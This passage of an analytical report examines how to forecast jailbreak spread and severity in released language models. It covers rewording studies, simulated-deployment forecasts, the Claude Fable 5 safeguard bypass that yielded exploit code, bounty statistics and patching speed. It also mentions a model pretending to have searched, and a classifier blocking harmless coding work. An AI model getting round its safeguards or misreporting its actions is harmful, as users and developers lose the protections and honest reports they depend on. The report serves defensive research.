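The chance of a harmful answer can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways that were not meant to trick the target model. For one question put to the open model Phi-4, the most effective rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A forecast for a copied exploit should therefore cover the variants that people are likely to produce once a developer blocks the original, rather than only the original wording.

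The same study used 30% of these rewordings to forecast the worst of the remaining 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. But the test was easy, because the random split put rewordings of the same question in both groups, and the group being forecast was only 2.3 times as large as the other.

Testers can't test for an exploit that nobody has invented. At best, they can assume a success rate for it, perhaps based on past universal jailbreaks, and check after release whether users have started sending something new. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes an alarm that goes off when the inputs to a safety classifier no longer resemble those it was set up for. However, alarms can be slow. In one test in *Available Guardrails*, the same queries began to have different outcomes in 2.5% of cases, and monitoring caught this within 2,000 checks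 only 11% of the time.

### Forecasts built on production traffic

A developer can test a new model on queries that people sent to its previous model, instead of writing test queries. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They cut off each conversation after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and used an AI grader to count replies that broke the rules. After release, they graded real conversations in the same way and compared the rates.

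In performative prediction terms, this forecast is the decoupled performative risk. It reflects the actual mix of users, including any already attempting jailbreaks, but omits requests prompted by a weakness that only the new model has.

The method correctly predicted whether a type of forbidden content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 of the 13 right. When smaller changes were included, the method got 20 of 27 right and the usual test got 16. A set of difficult prompts may therefore be a poor guide to how often a failure will occur, even if it is good at finding the failure.

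The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although they revised them after the model's release. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each type of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. They did better mainly where rates had changed substantially, which is hard to know in advance.

The largest error was a factor of 21. The team predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual figure was 35.2. The error arose mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real software environment closely enough, and changes in what users sent contributed little. With a perfect simulation of that environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

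That result suggests that ordinary changes in use between releases are manageable, but it is weak evidence about surges because the comparison covered only days 7 to 21 after the release of GPT-5.4. In the invented press-led surge described earlier, 83% of the people who would ever try the prompt had done so by day 7, so a surge like that could have mostly passed before the counting began.

Williams and colleagues list world events among the things that can change what users send, and they describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled. Simulations can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million. Extrapolating from elicitation probabilities might help because it extends beyond the sample, though simulation has the advantage of starting from realistic queries.

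For a typical type of misbehaviour, the rate also varied more within one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Updates to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this variation. The study did not look for effects of publicity. A single forecast for a model's whole time in service would hide these changes, so the researchers suspect that using only the most recent conversations would work better.

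Outsiders can try a rougher version. When the team replaced its private data with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew only from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. WildChat includes thousands of uses of known jailbreaks, so a researcher could vary the share of those conversations in the sample and make forecasts for several mixes of users. Nobody seems to have done this yet. The results would probably understate what a new jailbreak could do, because developers have had years to block the ones in WildChat.

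## Pre-release red-teaming compared with what followed release

OpenAI could check its simulated forecasts because it counted the same failures before and after each release. Red-teaming results are harder to check. They usually come as a statement that testers did or did not find a jailbreak, and people use that statement to predict four different things:

- whether a jailbreak exists
- how soon outsiders will find one
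- how easily other people can copy it
- how many people will try it

A test can be right about one of these and useless for the others, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before release. Bansal writes in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.

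Within days, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny claimed to have broken the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the company said that some of the posted answers did not come from Fable 5 and that others contained general information that was already public. In its view, a real jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something dangerous.

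A different finding, by researchers at Amazon, had much larger consequences. They had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

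The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Users had already found the first version too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

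Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. When it tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. It concludes that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which the safeguards block as a precaution.

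If those results are right, an attacker would have gained nothing by using Fable 5 for the tasks in Amazon's report. The results are weaker evidence of what the technique could have done with harder tasks. Flaws are also easier to spot in a short passage of code than in a large program, so the comparison depends on how much code the weaker models had to search. Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted its product back on sale. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine agrees that the bypass was minor at most, but admits to knowing very little about the specifics.

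The government's view of the flaw is less clear. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. According to the Miami Herald, CAISI approved the new safeguards before the controls ended. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on 1 July that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Officials may have approved it because the review convinced them the flaw was minor, or because they thought the flaw was serious but were satisfied with the repair.

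### Whether a jailbreak exists

Any new model can almost certainly be jailbroken. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make a model fully robust, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). A useful forecast therefore has to specify how serious a jailbreak must be to count.

Anthropic distinguishes three levels of jailbreak: a minor one gets answers that the safeguards block only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one gets a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one gets a whole class of dangerous behaviours. The Fable 5 bounty was for universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic knew of none by 30 June. The bounty's result therefore held up for those three weeks, but the model was offline for most of them because of a bypass that Anthropic classes as minor. A bounty that pays only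 for universal jailbreaks gives people little reason to report less serious ones.

Whether a model passes a test also depends on which attacks the testers tried. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks yielded no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attacks were a random sample of those that its toolkit of more than 60 published techniques can produce, the Fable 5 result would rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 0.2%. The result sets no such limit for techniques outside the toolkit, and FAR.AI says that meeting its standard does not make a model secure. FAR.AI also published the Fable 5 result four weeks after the new classifier arrived, so it may be poor evidence about the version that Anthropic released on 9 June.

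Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds against each of 54 models. This is more informative than reporting only whether a model can be broken, because almost every model can be and the chances differ widely. But each figure is an average over Gray Swan's own collection of attacks, and a viral prompt may work far better than that average.

### How soon outsiders find one

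A simple model shows how little a bounty can promise about speed. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of r per hour of effort. The chance of finding none in H hours is then

e^(−rH)

The chance of finding no jailbreaks in H hours falls to 5% when rH = 3, where r is the average number found per hour. A test that finds nothing in H hours therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/H. For 1,000 hours, that is one jailbreak per 333 hours. If 10,000 people each spent an hour on the model on release day, they could still find up to 30 on average. The true rate may be far lower, but the bounty alone can't show that.

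Anthropic's earlier classifiers, called Constitutional Classifiers, allow a rare comparison between a bounty and a public trial. They check what users ask and what the model answers. In Anthropic's automated tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, as Kumari reports. For the bounty, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype, and 183 took part, according to NeuronFeed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they spent over 3,000 hours on it. Nobody found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten of the forbidden questions they were given.

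In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight questions. About 340 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The result of the public challenge is consistent with that of the bounty. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours is compatible with a rate of up to one per 1,000 hours. At that highest rate, between three and four would be expected in the public challenge, and participants found one. The comparison is imperfect because the prototype tested in the bounty refused too many harmless questions, and Anthropic changed the system before the public challenge.

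| System | First test | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | One in about 3,700 hours of a public challenge |
| Claude Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours | Disputed public claims within days, and a bypass that Anthropic calls minor |

Hours spent are a poor way to compare red-teaming efforts because testers differ so much in skill. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and over seven hours in another released six months later. The later model's safeguards took roughly 40 times as long to break, but that was still far less than the 3,000 hours that bounty participants spent without success. The bounty tested a different system and defined success differently, and AISI's team specialises in this work.

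FAR.AI's results show the value of skill more directly. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 randomly assembled attacks were universal jailbreaks (6.3%), compared with 385 of the 500 that experts guided (77%). On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 (1.8%) and 231 (46%). Expert guidance raised the success rate about 12-fold on Grok and 26-fold on Gemini. A developer forecasting how soon outsiders will succeed would need to know how many experts will try, which an estimate of total public interest would not show.

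The time to discovery also differs from the time to publication. The government's order came three days after the release of Fable 5, but this doesn't show how long the Amazon researchers needed, because it is unclear when they began. Their report also reached officials before it reached the public. Other finders may have less reason to keep quiet. An AI Frontiers article co-written by Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Even well-connected researchers find that developers dispute how serious a jailbreak is and set their own timetable for fixing it. Someone who gets no satisfactory response may post the jailbreak instead, so how a developer treats reports could affect whether a surge happens.

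### How easily people can copy it

FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than $14,200. That cost matters very little once someone has published a jailbreak, because a beginner can paste it in ten seconds even if an expert took a month to develop it.

The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, whose first version appeared in November 2026, includes both ease of use and public availability. It gives a jailbreak four scores from zero to three. Ferreira describes what the lowest and highest scores mean:

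| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Similar to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack task, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continual steering by an expert | A novice can use it with little effort to automate a task |
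| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets limits on that rating. A jailbreak that offers nothing new therefore cannot rate highly just because it is easy to use. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework until then.

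"Ease of discovery" combines how hard a jailbreak is to find independently with whether it is already public, and a forecaster would want to separate the two. As with Anthropic's discoverability axis, publication alone can raise the score. If a prompt took months to develop but any novice could use it, its discovery score would rise only after someone leaked it. Until then, its high deployment score would be the better warning.

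Anthropic's July draft separates the skills more clearly. It scores "ease of weaponization" on the assumption that the attacker already has the jailbreak, so the difficulty of finding it doesn't count. A jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low, and one that works on the first or second try scores high. Reliability matters a great deal for casual imitators. Someone who makes two independent attempts has a 36% chance of success with a prompt that works 20% of the time, but only about a 4% chance with one that works 2% of the time. A persistent attacker could eventually succeed with either.

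Both scales rate how dangerous a jailbreak is, which can differ greatly from how popular it is. They cover only cyberattacks, so they exclude a prompt that makes a chatbot write erotica or insult its owner, however many people use it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's bypass offered no capability gain and would count as informational under Anthropic's own draft. Yet it led to a worldwide suspension and to headlines that could have inspired imitators.

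### How many people will try it

Testers could measure some of what makes a jailbreak spread, such as how much skill it requires. They could give its text to people with no experience of jailbreaking and count how many succeed within two attempts. That count would predict copying better than an expert's opinion of how easy the jailbreak looks.

People who learn of a jailbreak could also try it on other developers' models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calls the number of models and vendors affected the "blast radius" and rates a jailbreak as more severe if it works on more of them. More people could use a prompt that works on several models, and it remains worth sharing after one developer has blocked it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the least secure of the leading models that attackers can reach.

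A third measurable property is whether people would want to post the result. Grok's altered pictures needed no explanation, whereas a list of software vulnerabilities means nothing to most people. Testers could show a jailbreak's output to ordinary users and ask whether they would share it or try the prompt themselves. Stated intentions are unreliable, but the answers could at least help rank jailbreaks. No developer seems to publish a test like this.

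These measurements describe the prompt, but how large a crowd it draws also depends on who posts it, what else is in the news and how the authorities react. In the Fable 5 case, an export-control order three days after release probably attracted the most attention. No pre-release test could have included that order, and a tester who had found the same bypass and rated it minor would have had good reason to predict that few people would care.

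Whether the episode caused a surge in attempts is unknown, because Anthropic's account of it includes no count. The case is also unusual because Fable 5 was suspended while the story was at its height, so nobody could try the bypass on it then. People could have tried it on Claude Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model, but that would have been less interesting because those models gave similar answers anyway.

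Comparing the weeks before and after the suspension would be difficult even with Anthropic's logs. The model had been public for only three days beforehand, so there was hardly any baseline. By the time it returned, Anthropic had also changed the classifier. It had limited how much subscribers could use the model, which would reduce the number of jailbreak attempts, and started a programme inviting researchers to submit jailbreaks, which would increase it.

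The stricter classifier could also raise the number. It blocks more harmless requests, and people whose work it interrupts may look for a way around it. Most respondents to Grosse and Ebert's survey who had been refused did so. Some of the attempts in July may therefore have come from annoyed programmers who had never read about Amazon's report but would still count as adversarial users.

Anthropic could still get a rough answer by running the new classifier over the stored requests from all its models, including Opus 4.8, and counting how many accounts first used the reported technique each day. But the classifier flags some ordinary coding as the technique, so the count would have to exclude a large and uncertain number of innocent users. A distinctive prompt like DAN would be much easier to track.

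Software security has separate systems for rating how severe a flaw is and for predicting whether attackers will exploit it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* discusses Anthropic's plan to model its scale on CVSS, which rates severity. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days, and its developers can fit it to records of real attacks on thousands of flaws. To build an equivalent for jailbreaks, developers would need to pool records of which published prompts people copied and which they didn't. Even then, predicting whether anyone will use a jailbreak would be easier than predicting whether 100 people or 100,000 will.

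### How quickly a developer can block it

The number of imitators is hard to predict, but a developer can measure how fast it could stop them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea. The defender sees a few examples of a new family of jailbreaks, has a language model generate many variations, and trains a classifier to block both the examples and the variations. This should protect against the light rewording that defeated OpenAI's patch in November 2023.

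Given one example of each type of attack, the best version of the method cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 on further attacks of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 on attacks that differed more from the examples. The difference matters during a surge because the first copies will mostly be exact but later ones may not be. The results come from attacks researchers already knew about and models that are now old. Unlike the self-trained detector described earlier, which can learn to treat a new technique as harmless, this method starts from examples that somebody has correctly identified as jailbreaks, so it can't help until somebody notices the attack.

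How soon a working patch arrives matters more than its exact strength. The table uses the two invented surges from the section on the Bass model to show what share of the harmful outputs a patch would prevent if it cut the prompt's success rate from 20% to 2%.

| Patch arrives after | Surge led by the press | Surge led by sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 73% | 90% |
| 3 days | 46% | 89% |
| 7 days | 16% | 80% |
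| 18 days | Under 1% | 3% |

The last row is the 18 days from the export-control order to its removal. If Fable 5 had stayed online and Anthropic had taken that long to block a prompt spreading like either of these, the patch would have come too late to prevent much misuse. But the 18 days included a government review, so they are a poor measure of how fast the company can build a classifier. Taking the model offline stopped all misuse at once, but also stopped all legitimate use.

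Anthropic has since promised to begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and it is creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. This should help with jailbreaks that researchers report, but one that spreads through a closed Discord server or a newspaper may not reach those channels. The promise also doesn't cover prompts that are popular but not very dangerous.

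A developer could test its whole response to a new jailbreak before release. Outside testers would develop the jailbreak, keep it secret from the developer and send it in among simulated ordinary traffic. The developer would then record how many hours its staff took to notice the jailbreak, how many more they took to block it, and how many harmless requests the new block stopped. The testers would also need to send reworded copies after the first patch, because a block that holds for only a day would do little against a surge that lasts two weeks.
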